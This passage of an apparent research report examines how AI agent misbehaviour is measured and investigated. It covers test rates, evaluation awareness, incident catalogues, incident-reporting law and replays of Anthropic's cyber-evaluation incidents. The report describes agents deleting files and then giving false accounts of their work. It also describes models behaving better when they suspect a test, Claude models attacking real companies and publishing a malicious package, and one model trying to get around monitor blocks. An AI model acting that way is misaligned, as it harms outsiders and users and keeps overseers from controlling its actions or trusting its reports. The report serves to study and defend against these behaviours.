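| Claude Mythos 5.2 and Claude 5.5 models | Siren scenarios with misaligned use | 0.6–1.6% | 杨 |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | Siren scenarios with misaligned use | 12.7% | 杨 |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | Monitored completions with certain unsanctioned actions | Under 0.01% | Anthropic |
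| Claude Mythos Preview | Failures in a test of destructive actions | 0.8% | *Reckless Agentic Behavior* |
| GPT-5.4 | ChatGPT turns that misrepresent completed work | 0.26% | Williams and colleagues |

The two rates for Mythos 5.1 differ by a factor of more than 1,200. Both could be accurate. Every Siren scenario includes a temptation, while most real completions include none. The two rates also cover different kinds of violation, and one is calculated per scenario and the other per response.

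Even a rate this low could matter in long runs. If the rate were exactly 0.01% per completion, a run with 1,000 independent completions would have an almost 10% chance of containing at least one violation.

One company's figures for one model can differ this much, so comparing figures from different companies shows almost nothing about whose agents are safer. OpenAI's 0.26% is a rate of false statements in a chatbot, so it can't be compared with Anthropic's 0.8% for destructive actions. Comparing Claude Fable 5.2 with OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra or Google's Gemini 4 would require testing all three with the same tasks, tools, permissions, instructions and definition of a violation.

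Even when models take the same test, their ranking applies only to the situations in that test. Mythos 5 did worst in AISI's July test, but Anthropic wrote in the model's card that it showed more aligned behaviour than other developers' models. Anthropic's claim could still be right about a broad range of behaviour.

### When a model suspects a test

If a model behaves better when it thinks it is being tested, the measured rate will be too low. Most tests are easy to recognise. Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.2 judge whether transcripts came from a test or from real use. It labelled as tests at least 98.9% of the transcripts in every group of conventional tests, but only 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of replayed ones. Replaying real requests therefore removes most of the clues that reveal a test.

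A model may be able to recognise a test when asked, yet not think about it while working. Every SWE-bench transcript looked like a test to the judge, but the model's written reasoning never showed that it thought its alignment was being tested. The reasoning did show this in 26.8% of cases in tests designed to catch scheming, compared with 0.018% in real use. The problem is therefore worst in the tests that look for deliberate misbehaviour.

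A model can also recognise a test without writing anything about it. For Mythos 5.2, Anthropic used tools that examine the model's internal workings, and a judge scored how much the model's belief that it was being tested had shaped its actions. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, reports that this belief was connected to a concrete choice in 43% of transcripts from an automated behavioural audit, compared with 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how much better or worse this made the model behave.

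The size of the effect could vary enormously. Let a be the share of test runs in which the model acts on its suspicion, and suppose that it never commits a violation in those runs. If the test finds a violation rate of m, the rate when the model suspects nothing is

m / (1 − a)

If an agent suspects a test in 43% of runs and behaves perfectly in all of them, a measured rate of 1% would correspond to a real rate of about 1.8%. If it suspects a test in 90% of runs, the real rate would be 10%. Perfect behaviour under suspicion is an extreme assumption, but without an estimate like the one cheema asks for, nobody knows how much to correct the measured rate.

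Suspecting a test can also raise the measured rate, particularly in hacking tests. An agent that thinks its target is fictional may do things it would refuse to do to real people. Claude Opus 4.7's attack on a real company may be an example.

### Tests without the product's safeguards

Many tests run the model without the safeguards users would have, which tends to make the measured rate too high. 杨 notes that Siren's basic results come from models without the safeguards in Anthropic's products. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the rate AISI measured for Mythos 5, 9 of 43 runs, is a poor predictor of the rate for Fable 5, which has cyber safeguards that the test lacked.

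According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), the two products use the same underlying model, but Fable has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology. A test of the model alone therefore can't give the right rate for both. The rates should differ most for hacking, because a filter that blocks dangerous cyber work won't necessarily stop an agent from deleting the wrong folder.

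Testing the bare model is still useful because it shows what could happen if a safeguard failed or a user switched it off. It can also reveal that a model has become more likely to overstep, which a good filter could hide. But a company that wants to know how many incidents to expect has to test the whole product, including the harness, prompts and permissions that its customers will use.

Test awareness often makes the measured rate too low and missing safeguards often make it too high, but the two errors don't necessarily cancel out. Suppose a test of the bare model finds violations in 1% of runs, and the released product adds a classifier that blocks 83% of them, the share that auto mode blocked in Anthropic's test on 52 real overeager actions. If the model suspected a test in 43% of the runs and behaved perfectly in those as a result, the product's real rate would be about 0.3%. If it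 did so in 90% of them, the real rate would be 1.7%. The measured 1% would be more than three times the real rate in the first case and about 40% below it in the second.

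## What do reported incidents show?

Users and AI companies have reported incidents that show what has gone wrong outside the test situations researchers chose, including in ordinary work. Four collections of incidents focus on agents.

Zhong and colleagues collected 290 reports of agents misusing files, dated between February 2024 and March 2026. Of these, 205 were GitHub issues, which are public fault reports to a program's developers. The rest came from social media, product forums, blogs and a US government database of software flaws. The reports cover 13 harnesses, most often Claude Code (97 reports) and Codex (61). The researchers excluded cases where the user had explicitly asked for the destructive action. The 290 reports consist of 158 incidents with confirmed harm, 49 demonstrated attacks and 83 weaknesses, meaning flaws that nobody had shown to cause damage.

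*The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) draws on a wider range of sources, including security advisories, research demonstrations, press reports and legal records. Its 487 records run from 2022 to early September 2026. The main analysis covers the 336 in which a generative AI system took the action itself, and excludes cases where the AI was only a target or a person acted on its output.

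*Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026) looked for scheming, which it defines as the covert pursuit of misaligned goals. The researchers collected about 3.4 million posts from X that mentioned AI and included an image or a link to a conversation. One model filtered out most of the posts, and another scored the remaining 183,420 from 0 to 9. The researchers kept those that scored at least 5 and merged posts about the same event, which left 698 incidents between October 2025 and March 2026.

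METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* is the smallest catalogue, with 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against the user's intention. METR excluded tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, but included some cases where models cheated on its own capability tests.

| Collection | Main sources | What qualifies | Unit | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhong and colleagues | GitHub issues | Misuse of files that the user didn't explicitly request | Report | 158 incidents, 49 exploits, 83 weaknesses |
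| Kumar and colleagues | 17 kinds of public source | Agent-related event or flaw with a supporting quotation | Event, campaign or flaw | 336 records in the main group, 81 with real harm |
| Shaffer Shane and colleagues | Posts on X | Evidence of scheming or related behaviour, scoring 5 or more | Incident | 698 incidents |
| *Documented AI Agent Incidents* | Company documents and METR's tests | Deliberate action against the user's intention | Incident | 44 incidents, 25 with both overreach and deception |

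The total of these counts, 1,519, means very little because the same event could be in several collections, and one record in the registry can stand for a whole malware campaign. None of the collections gives a rate, because nobody knows how many runs produced the incidents. Without a rate, it is unclear whether 698 incidents is alarming, as it would be in 10,000 runs, or a remarkably good record, as it would be in a billion.

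### What was damaged, and who noticed?

Overwritten and deleted files made up most of the damage in Zhong and colleagues' reports. Among cases with a known outcome, 60% ended in full recovery, 23% in total loss and 17% in partial loss, such as the loss of work not yet saved in Git.

Where the researchers could tell, users noticed the damage immediately in 83% of cases, later in 10% and never in 8%. These figures are a poor guide to how often damage goes unnoticed in general, because users can't post about damage they never notice. Security researchers reported the cases that users never noticed, which typically involved agents silently leaking credentials.

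Agents seldom told users about the harm they had caused. In the reports that described the agent's reaction, 68% of agents carried on as if nothing had gone wrong, 21% recognised the harm and apologised, and 11% gave a false account, such as invented test results. Right after erasing a file, one agent reported that no problems had occurred. People may be more likely to complain about an agent that hides its mistake, so these figures could overstate how often agents fail to disclose harm in ordinary use. They still show that users can't rely on an agent's closing message to find out about damage.

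Shaffer Shane and colleagues don't report how often the damage was undone, but they judge most of the harm in their incidents to be minor or easy to reverse. Some incidents were more serious. Claude Code deleted a live system that held two and a half years of student submissions. Google's coding tool Antigravity, asked to clear a cache, erased a user's whole D: drive, including years of photographs. An agent managing a cryptocurrency fund sent tokens worth about $270,000 to a stranger who had asked for a tiny fraction of that.

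The registry can't add much on recovery, because too few of its sources say whether anyone could reverse the damage.

### Shares of causes

Zhong and colleagues also classified all 290 reports by cause. The harness contributed to 218 (75%), the model to 168 (58%) and the user to 105 (36%). The percentages add up to more than 100% because one report can have several causes.

| Cause | Reports out of 290 |
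|---|---:|
| Model took an action that didn't match the user's intent | 130 |
| Model didn't follow instructions | 56 |
| Model followed an attacker's hidden instructions | 21 |
| Harness's guardrails failed | 147 |
| Harness's permission policy was too loose or too strict | 130 |
| User had turned on automatic approval | 80 |
| Approval prompt didn't show what the command would do | 31 |

The reports don't show that better harnesses would have prevented three quarters of the reported problems. Nearly any accident can count against the harness, because a guardrail contributes to a failure by not stopping it. The sources also skew toward harness faults, since people who file GitHub issues are usually asking the harness's developers to fix something, and a report of a weakness may describe a faulty guardrail even when no model did anything wrong.

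One Cursor user turned off delete protection so that the agent could clean up duplicate files. The agent later deleted 90% of the project. One could reasonably blame the protection for being too strict for the job, the user for removing it, and the model for deleting far more than it should have.

The reports also include 28, about one in ten, in which compaction removed an instruction from the agent's context. These reports support the experiments on compaction with evidence from real use. The exact number is less certain, because many users can't see what was in the model's context and so can't tell a lost instruction from an ignored one (38 reports).

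Prompt injection played a part in only 21 reports, or 7%, so attackers explain a small share of reported file accidents. The same may not be true of leaks, which are easier to miss than a deleted folder.

The cause is harder to establish for scheming. Shaffer Shane and colleagues include the OpenClaw inbox deletion under misalignment because the agent ignored several orders to stop, but lost or undelivered instructions could also explain this. The researchers told their scoring model to assume an ordinary error when in doubt, but they acknowledge that there is no clear line between following instructions badly and pursuing a different goal.

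The count also depends heavily on the cutoff score. Of the 698 incidents, 516 received a 5, the lowest passing score, which allows for partial evidence, minor behaviour or some doubt about credibility. A cutoff of 6 would have left 182 incidents, and a cutoff of 7 would have left 30.

### Does the registry show that autonomy causes harm?

Kumar and colleagues labelled each record in the registry by how independently the system acted during the event. Among the 336 records in the main group, the share with real harm rises from 8% for assistants to 54% for fully autonomous systems. At first sight, this is strong evidence that autonomy is dangerous. The last column below adds together their figures for security disclosures and research demonstrations.

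| How independently the system acted | Records | With real harm | Disclosures and demonstrations |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Assistant | 83 | 7 (8%) | 76 (92%) |
| Needed approval | 25 | 2 (8%) | 23 (92%) |
| Semi-autonomous | 169 | 40 (24%) | 117 (69%) |
| Fully autonomous | 59 | 32 (54%) | 26 (44%) |

The last column explains most of the pattern. A researcher who finds a flaw and tells the company about it usually hasn't harmed anyone. Records about assistants come overwhelmingly from such work, so few of them involve harm. When Kumar and colleagues reweighted the full catalogue to give every level of autonomy the same mix of records, the shares with harm became 42%, 41%, 34% and 45%. (These aren't good estimates of risk either, since the approval group has only one or two records in some categories.)

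Even the overall share of records with real harm, 24%, depends on which sources are included. One independent security website supplied 75 of the 336 records, none with real harm. Without that site, the share rises to 31%, and without the ten largest sources it rises to 40%.

Only 38 of the 336 records describe failures with no attacker involved, and 34 of those failures caused real harm. These are the closest records to mistakes and unsanctioned steps. It is unclear from them whether wider access makes such failures more common, because the registry lists tool access as "unknown" in all 487 records.

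Kumar and colleagues state these limits clearly and warn against using the registry to rank companies or estimate risk. Their employer sells security products for agents, so the warning runs against its commercial interest.

### Companies that disclose more look worse

Differences in disclosure can distort comparisons between companies. Of the 44 incidents in METR's catalogue, 21 come from Anthropic's system cards, 3 from an OpenAI blog post and 18 from METR's own tests. Companies shared the other 2 anonymously.

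Anthropic has seven times as many entries as OpenAI because it described more incidents in enough detail for METR to include them. The difference doesn't show that Anthropic's models misbehave seven times as often. If Anthropic had published nothing, it would have no entries instead of 21, and its models would look better even though their behaviour was the same.

The same problem affects comparisons between one company's models. Thirteen of the 21 incidents involve Claude Mythos Preview, seven involve Opus 4.7 and only one involves Opus 4.6. Yet Opus 4.6 failed Anthropic's test of destructive actions about ten times as often as Mythos Preview. METR was looking for deliberate overreach, which is different from the behaviour Anthropic tested, so Mythos Preview could really be worse on one measure and better on the other. But Mythos Preview could also have more reported incidents because Anthropic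 wrote a longer system card for it or disclosed its behaviour more openly.

How METR selected its own cases also affects the numbers. It found more than 100 solutions that it judged to be cheating, but included only those that seemed most interesting after a quick review.

METR scored each incident for deception and for overreach, meaning how far the agent knowingly exceeded its task. The scores depend on how much oversight people would have needed to catch or stop the agent. In five incidents, the agent took active steps that could have fooled a user even on closer review. None of the agents effectively disabled a monitor or erased the evidence from its logs, so METR concludes that routine monitoring could have caught all 44 incidents.

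This is reassuring about those 44 incidents but weaker evidence about agents in general, because an agent that successfully erased the evidence of its actions would be much less likely to appear in a catalogue. METR says it can't rule out far more severe incidents that companies missed or kept private.

### Have reports grown faster than use?

Shaffer Shane and colleagues counted 65 incidents in the first month of their study and 319 in the last, a 4.9-fold increase in about four months. Posts that passed the first filter grew only 1.7-fold, and negative posts about AI in general grew 1.3-fold. People talking more about AI misbehaving therefore doesn't fully explain the rise.

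But neither comparison measures how much people used agents. No source here measures use for the same products and period, so these data can't show whether reports grew faster than use.

Growth in use could plausibly explain the whole increase. Stein measured a rise in monthly downloads of MCP tools that, at a steady pace, amounts to almost a fivefold increase every four months. Downloads are a crude measure of use, and the pace may not have been steady, so the close match with 4.9 is partly luck. The number of Claude Code users also doubled in early 2026, during the study period.

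Other changes could have raised the count even if agents misbehaved no more often than before. OpenClaw appeared in November 2025, giving hobbyists an agent with wide access to their machines. People may also have become more likely to post screenshots of accidents after seeing a few that were widely shared. Shaffer Shane and colleagues acknowledge all these possibilities and don't claim that agents had become more inclined to scheme.

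### One event in several databases

The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that groups news articles about AI incidents and uses AI to describe them. One entry, *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul*, covers the hacking tests in which a misconfiguration left Claude models connected to the internet.

The entry's URL contains the date 1 September 2026, but its summary places the events between April and July. The AI Incident Database, a separate public collection, records Claude Opus 4.7's attack on a real company, which appears to be one of the same events. AI Incident Database's *AI evaluation organizations* gives the attack's date as 30 July. A chart of incidents per month could therefore show the same behaviour in spring, July or September, depending on the database and date used, and could mistake a rise in news coverage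 for a rise in incidents.

The number of incidents also varies by source. The OECD's single entry describes unauthorised access to three organisations. Anthropic later counted four incidents across seven runs. The AI Incident Database lists 16 reports under its one record, so counting articles would give another total.

The entry's automatic labels are partly right. "Digital security" is a sensible industry label, and the harm was real. But the monitor lists the AI system's task as "Event/anomaly detection", which would suit a program that spots suspicious payments, whereas these models were trying to break into systems. A researcher who relied on that label would probably miss this case when searching for agent incidents, and would wrongly count it in a study of detection software.

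Merging duplicate reports helps, but it requires judgement. Kumar and colleagues reduced 602 candidates to 487 records, and Shaffer Shane and colleagues reduced 895 posts to 698 incidents. Both teams matched reports partly by similar wording. This method could wrongly merge posts from two users whose agents each deleted a database in the same week, or count a single deletion twice because two accounts of it were worded differently.

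### What a collection can establish

A single well-documented case is enough to show that a kind of failure happens outside the laboratory. In the highest-scoring incident in Shaffer Shane and colleagues' study, an agent proposed a code change to matplotlib, a widely used Python library. After a volunteer maintainer, Scott Shambaugh, rejected the change, the agent published a blog post accusing him of prejudice and gatekeeping. Shambaugh wrote his own account, and the agent's owner later released the agent's standing instructions, which didn't explicitly call for such behaviour. Because evidence came from both sides, this case is much stronger than one supported only by a screenshot.

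Reports can also show how a failure unfolds. In one of Zhong and colleagues' cases, an agent installing an MCP server corrupted a settings file, then did greater damage by deleting it, losing the settings and tokens for every server. A count of deletions would not show this sequence. The case suggests that an agent should have a way to undo its last step before it attempts a repair.

Zhong and colleagues built and tested a remedy along these lines, a file system called YoloFS. It keeps an agent's changes separate from the real files until the user accepts them. After each command, it takes a snapshot and shows the agent what changed, so the agent can go back if something looks wrong. It also asks the user before the agent opens sensitive files, because reading a secret cannot be undone.

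With YoloFS, agents noticed and reversed the damage in eight of 11 tasks with hidden destructive side effects. In the other three, the agent mistook the changes for part of the job, but the user could still reject them. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded as often as before and asked the user fewer questions. Eleven tasks is a small test, and YoloFS can't undo actions on a remote database. The incident reports didn't establish how often agents cause such damage, but they showed the researchers what to build and test.

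Collections are less useful for learning what stops a failure. For 390 of the registry's 487 records, the source has no information about how any safeguard performed. People also rarely report a control that worked, so if a permission prompt prevents a thousand deletions and lets one through, a collection may include only the one it let through.

Finally, a collection of incidents can expose gaps in tests. Kumar and colleagues compared their registry with InjecAgent, a set of 1,054 test cases for agents that all involve an attacker's hidden instruction. An agent could pass every case and still delete the wrong database without an attacker, as happened at PocketOS.

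### Who has to report an incident?

Nearly all the reports in these collections were voluntary. As of December 2026, the law requires only certain companies to report, and mostly about very serious events.

California's main rule, *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53; California Legislature, 2025), applies to developers of frontier models, defined as general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. A developer must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. Reports about models below the computing threshold are voluntary, however capable the models are.

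Four kinds of event count:

- Unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it works), or their alteration or theft, if this leads to death or injury.
- Harm from a catastrophic risk, which means a single event that contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in damage.
- Loss of control of a model, if this causes death or injury.
- A model's use of deception against its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

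Under SB 53, only the deception category can include an event that causes no harm. That category excludes deception during evaluations designed to elicit it, but the law has no general exception for testing or internal use. An event during an ordinary test can therefore count, and the incident report must state whether the event involved internal use of the model.

The PocketOS deletion falls far below these thresholds. More surprisingly, Pho (2026) reports in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that, according to the state, the Hugging Face intrusion did too. Only the deception category looks like a possible fit, because some of the agents planned to fool OpenAI's automated scorer in a test designed to measure hacking rather than deception. But the behaviour would also have had to show a materially higher catastrophic risk, which leaves a lot of room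 for judgement.

Pho reports that SB 53's author, Scott Wiener, thinks Governor Gavin Newsom should have signed Wiener's earlier, broader bill. OpenAI had opposed SB 53 but asked California to strengthen it after the intrusion, according to Constantin's *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (2026). LAist's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans after rejecting tougher law* (2026) reports that in September, Newsom ordered state agencies to develop new safety plans that revive parts of the bill he had vetoed. New York and Illinois have also enacted frontier-AI laws that cover incident reporting, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

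The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold, and requires the provider of such a model to report serious incidents. An incident is serious if it leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, serious harm to property or the environment, or a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights. If an agent oversteps without causing any of these results, the provider doesn't have to report it. Shaffer Shane and colleagues say the Act's reporting deadlines range from 2 to 15 days and argue that an emergency response may need information within hours.

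The July 2025 version of the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models gives signatories five days to make a first report of a serious cybersecurity breach involving their model. The code covers the model's whole life cycle, so the rule could apply to an attack on an outsider during testing. The Hugging Face intrusion seems to fit this rule much better than it fits SB 53.

The public will see little of what companies report in California. SB 53 exempts the reports from the state's public records law, and the Office of Emergency Services will publish only anonymised, combined information each year, starting in January 2027. Developers must give the date, a short description and the reason the event qualifies, but they don't have to say how many times the model had run without such an incident.

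## How is the cause of an incident established?

After an incident, people want to know whose agent it was, which step and which component caused the outcome, and who is responsible. Investigators can answer one of these questions without settling the others. At PocketOS, everyone knew whose agent had deleted the database and which request had done it, but Crane and Abdelwahab still disagree about who should have prevented it. Hugging Face found an intruder in its systems but did not know who was running it.

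### Whose agent was it?

Hugging Face locked out the last of the agents on 13 July 2026, and OpenAI linked the intrusion to its own tests a week later. By then Hugging Face had contacted the FBI, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. Hugging Face's forensic analysis counted roughly 17,600 automated actions over two and a half days. Such logs can show what an intruder did and which network addresses it used, but they may not reveal who launched it, especially if the agent has left its own network and is using stolen credentials.

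OpenAI had better evidence but was slow to understand it. Lu and Bengio (2026), in *AI SAFETY*, note that an OpenAI team saw some unauthorised communication and internet access in late May but didn't recognise its significance. Security monitoring prompted the wider investigation only on 19 July.

Anthropic took longer to discover its own incidents. The earliest happened in January 2026, and the company found it in August. By 30 July, Anthropic had reached two of the three organisations affected by the other incidents, and neither had noticed anything. Outsiders can sometimes help once they know what to look for. *The recent Anthropic security incident* (Hakan, 2026) describes how a member of an online group that traces agents' activity on the open web identified the software package Claude had published. The member probably did so after Anthropic had announced that such a package existed.

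*Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) assesses agent identifiers and activity logs as ways to make tracing easier. An identifier is a label on an agent's requests. It shows that an AI system is involved and can identify the agent and its deployer. A cryptographic signature could stop others from forging the label. The deployer could then use a log of each agent's actions to match a complaint to a run.

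Agent identifiers would help most in ordinary use. Lu and Bengio cite an ABC News report of an Australian user who asked an OpenClaw agent whether it could move him up the waiting list for a gym class. The agent cancelled the place of the person at the front of the list, which moved its user from fourth to third, and then couldn't restore the cancelled place. An identifier could have shown the gym that an agent had made the request, and for whom.

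An identifier attached to an agent's requests would help less if the agent has escaped its sandbox. If the harness adds the identifier as requests leave the company's network, an agent that finds another way out will send requests without one. The developer's own logs would then matter more, if the agent couldn't alter them. Lu and Bengio propose copying an agent's actions and network traffic through a one-way channel to a separate monitor, so that the agent can't see or edit the copy.

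### The but-for test

Under the but-for test, which comes from law, a factor is a cause if the harm would not have happened without it. Several factors can pass the test at once. PocketOS would have kept its database if the agent had stopped to ask, if nobody had left a powerful token in an unrelated file, or if Railway's API had required confirmation from a person who understood the request. Passing therefore doesn't make a factor the main cause, and causes need not add up to 100%, as Zhong and colleagues' overlapping figures illustrate.

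A factor can also fail the test and still matter. Suppose an agent finds two access tokens, either of which would let it delete a database. It uses the first, but would have used the second if the first had been missing. Each token fails the test on its own, because the agent would still have deleted the database without it. Removing both would have prevented the deletion, so investigators have to test some factors together.

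Agents add a further complication because the same model can act differently when it faces the same situation twice. The useful question is then how much a factor changes the probability of harm:

effect = P(harm with the factor) − P(harm without it)

Investigators can test what caused an agent's harmful action by approximately rerunning the incident with one detail changed. They cut the transcript off just before an important step, edit one piece of it, and have the model continue many times. If the harmful action becomes much rarer after the edit, this is evidence that the edited factor mattered. Anthropic did this for the incidents it disclosed in July 2026.

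### Six runs in Anthropic's tests

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that a review of 141,006 runs found six affected runs in three incidents. A fourth incident, discovered later, brought the total to seven runs. The models were looking for hidden data in a fictional company's systems, and the prompt described the environment as a simulation without internet access. The environment did have internet access because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, which had supplied it.

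Claude Opus 4.7 was the model in four of the six runs. After failing to reach its goal on the intended target, it found a real company with nearly the same name and attacked that instead. It got into a database holding several hundred rows of live data, and in the most aggressive run it deleted a user's account. It recognised in all four runs that the system was real, but never stopped for that reason.

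Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package in PyPI, the public library from which most Python software is installed. Early in its run it wrote that doing this on the real internet would be "NOT okay". It then decided that it was in a simulation, partly because the date on the systems was 2026. To open the accounts it needed, it even looked for money to pay for a phone number. PyPI removed the package within an hour, but outside systems had already installed it.

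The remaining run involved an internal research model whose target shut down automatically after 24 hours. The model looked for a replacement, scanned about 9,000 addresses and broke into one company's application. Later it recognised that it was dealing with a real company and stopped.

### The open connection

The open connection was clearly a but-for cause. Without it, the models could have reached outsiders only by breaking out of the test environment, and Anthropic found no deliberate attempt to do that.

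But the connection led to harm only if a model attacked what it found. The 141,006 runs can't show how often models with an open connection did this, because Anthropic doesn't say how many runs had one.

### The prompt

The prompt made a false statement about internet access and didn't limit where the model could search for the hidden data. In July, Anthropic thought that a clear statement of scope would probably have kept Claude off the internet altogether.

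Anthropic later tested part of this by adding to Mythos 5's transcript a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope. Without a reminder, the model never stopped. It stopped in 90% of replays when the reminder was the last thing it read before acting, in 55% when one turn of its own work came in between, and in 40% when three turns did.

The missing scope rule therefore seems to be a cause, but the size of its effect is hard to judge. A rule in the opening prompt would have been far more than three turns away by the time Mythos 5 published anything. But a rule at the start might have prevented the plan from forming, whereas the reminder had to interrupt a plan already under way. OpenAI's agents broke a clear restriction in their ExploitGym prompt, so a scope rule alone isn't reliable.

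Anthropic now recommends that test prompts give boundaries as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", instead of as descriptions of the environment. The change makes sense because a description can be false. If a model is told it has no internet connection and then finds one that works, it may reasonably doubt its other beliefs about the test. An instruction not to use the internet would still apply.

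### The missing live monitor

Nobody was watching these runs closely enough to intervene. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says the company monitored some high-risk evaluations in real time but generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts afterwards. The company has since built a monitor that blocks an attempt to escape a test, ends the run and alerts a person.

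A monitor might have prevented the harm, depending on which one Anthropic had used. The new blocking monitors reliably catch these behaviours. Claude Fable 5's cyber safeguards would also have stopped all three incidents, but only by stopping the tests themselves. The safeguards triggered within the first 7,000 tokens, on instructions that openly described a hacking exercise.

The classifier in Claude Code's auto mode would have denied 66% of Mythos 5's actions and 55% of Opus 4.7's, but only 7% of the internal model's, possibly because that run looked so much like a normal hacking exercise. In a few replays, Mythos 5 often tried to get around the blocks, but its changes were fairly simple and auto mode blocked them too.

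Anthropic also tried an offline monitor, which reviews transcripts after the event. It flagged about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, because the model's written reasoning led it to treat the environment as simulated. When Anthropic removed that reasoning and left the actions and results, the monitor flagged about 50%. Listing "no monitoring" as a cause would therefore be incomplete, because one of the available monitors would have cleared the worst run.

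### The model's own judgement

Testing the model's judgement requires keeping the rest of the situation the same. Anthropic gave Mythos 5 and other models the transcript up to the point where Mythos 5 committed to publishing the package, and had each take one more turn. Mythos 5 held back about 23% of the time, Mythos 5.1 about 85% and Opus 5 every time. In replays from the point where Opus 4.7 discovered the real company, Opus 4.7 held back about 17% of the time and Mythos 5.1 about 82%.

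On those figures, the choice of model passes the but-for test as clearly as many of the surrounding factors. But the ranking isn't stable. At the point in the internal model's transcript where that model came across neighbouring systems, Opus 5 almost never held back, while the older Opus 4.6 held back about 85% of the time.

The three models also responded to different kinds of evidence.

| Model | What it wrote about its target | What it did | What reliably stopped it in replays |
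|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 | Real, but part of the exercise | Continued | A firm note from the operator prohibiting access |
| Mythos 5 | Simulated, despite early doubts | Continued until time ran out | An explicit statement that the system was on the public internet |
| Internal research model | Simulated, then real | Stopped | A statement, placed in its own reasoning, that the target was real |

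More evidence that the company was real made almost no difference to how often Opus 4.7 acted against it. The model took some action against the company in 69% of unaltered replays and 67% of replays that included a record showing the business was years old. When the company's system displayed a banner forbidding access, the figure fell to 23%. More serious actions, such as changing data or trying to bypass a login, fell from 20.8% to 2.1%.

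If the banner never provoked an attack that wouldn't otherwise have happened, these figures give a rough estimate of how often its absence was necessary:

(20.8 − 2.1) / 20.8 ≈ 90%

About nine in ten of the serious attacks in the replays depended on permission being unclear. The percentages are consistent with 48 replays per condition, which would mean ten serious attacks without the banner and one with it. With so few cases, the 90% could easily be off by a fair amount.

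Mythos 5's behavior was more troubling. When signs of a real system were added at the point where it committed to its plan, it wrote that the target might be real in about 88% of replays, up from about 11%. But it still took the next step outside its test environment about 45% of the time, as it had before. Only an unambiguous statement that the system was live stopped it from uploading the package by its original route, and even then it looked for a simulated way to upload it in 22% of replays.

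In July, the internal model looked best, and Anthropic thought its contrast with the other models might mean that more advanced models behave more appropriately. Replays weakened that interpretation. When Anthropic restarted the run from the point where the model had recognised the real company, the model stopped within ten actions in only 5.5% of attempts. If that chance applied independently to each block of ten actions, the model would have a 43% chance of stopping within 100 actions and a 94% chance within 500. If the decisions were strongly linked, it might never have stopped. Anthropic doesn't know which is closer to the truth.

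The lack of a way to quit the task also mattered. When Anthropic added a command that let the internal model end a broken task without penalty, the model gave up within four turns of losing its target in every replay. In the fourth incident, an early version of Opus 4.6 accidentally made its own target unreachable and tried to abandon the task, but the command failed because of a fault in Anthropic's harness. The model tried to quit seven more times during the run, and between attempts it broke into an outsider's machine.

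### An operational failure or an alignment failure?

In July, Anthropic considered the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". It argued that the models had followed their instructions but falsely, and arguably reasonably, believed that everything around them was simulated.

That argument never fitted Opus 4.7, as Anthropic's own post made fairly clear. The model knew the company was real and attacked it anyway. One can still defend the operational view because Opus 4.7 usually thought it had permission, the names nearly matched, and the prompt set no limits. Its response to the banner suggests that its belief in permission partly influenced its behavior. But it raised the question of permission in only 1.5% of replays, and it deleted an account on a system it believed had real users. A human tester who found real customers' data would be expected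 to ask before going further.

By the end of August, Anthropic had described the incidents as an operational security failure combined with two alignment problems. In September, it withdrew its July view. It now says the models were reckless and their reasoning was biased, in that they read evidence in whatever way justified carrying on.

The evidence of bias is strongest for Mythos 5. Anthropic showed fresh copies of the model each tool result from its run, one at a time, and the copies judged 79% of the results to be signs of a real system. During the run, the model clearly treated incoming evidence as a sign of a real system in about 1% of its actions. Part of this gap could arise because only the copies were asked directly about realism. Still, the original described the results as part of a simulation in 72% of its actions.

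The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* describes the four incidents as a problem in the supply chain for evaluations rather than four independent model failures, since all four happened in environments built by the same partner. This view is nearly the opposite of Anthropic's revised one. The shared partner explains how all four models came to have an open connection, but not why different models behaved so differently when they read the same transcript.

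Both views can be right because they compare the incidents with different things. The open connection made the difference if the comparison is with the same model in a sealed environment, and the model made the difference if the comparison is with another model that had the same connection. A company choosing what to fix needs both comparisons, so calling an incident "closer to" one kind of failure isn't very useful. Lu and Bengio sort failures in the 2026 incidents into model-level and system-level ones, but they put failing to stop or ask for help under both.

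The model's judgement was also partly the result of decisions by people. Anthropic trained two versions of Mythos 5, one of which practised on tasks that were impossible for a legitimate reason and rewarded the model only for accepting failure. The company released the other version because it suspected that these tasks made the model lazy and because its staff found the other version more usable. It now calls removing the tasks a mistake and thinks this probably contributed to the model's unusual misalignment. In a later experiment that supports this view, a version trained with more of these tasks from the same point midway through training averaged 2.8 on a ten-point scale of biased reasoning, compared with about 4.1 for Mythos 5.

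### Finding the decisive step

Mythos 5's run contained 1,881 actions, so it is difficult to decide where to look for the cause. The model reached the internet at about action 30, committed to its plan at about action 67, and published the package at about action 1,400. Preventing any of these steps might have prevented the harm, although the first step, reaching the internet, did no damage by itself.

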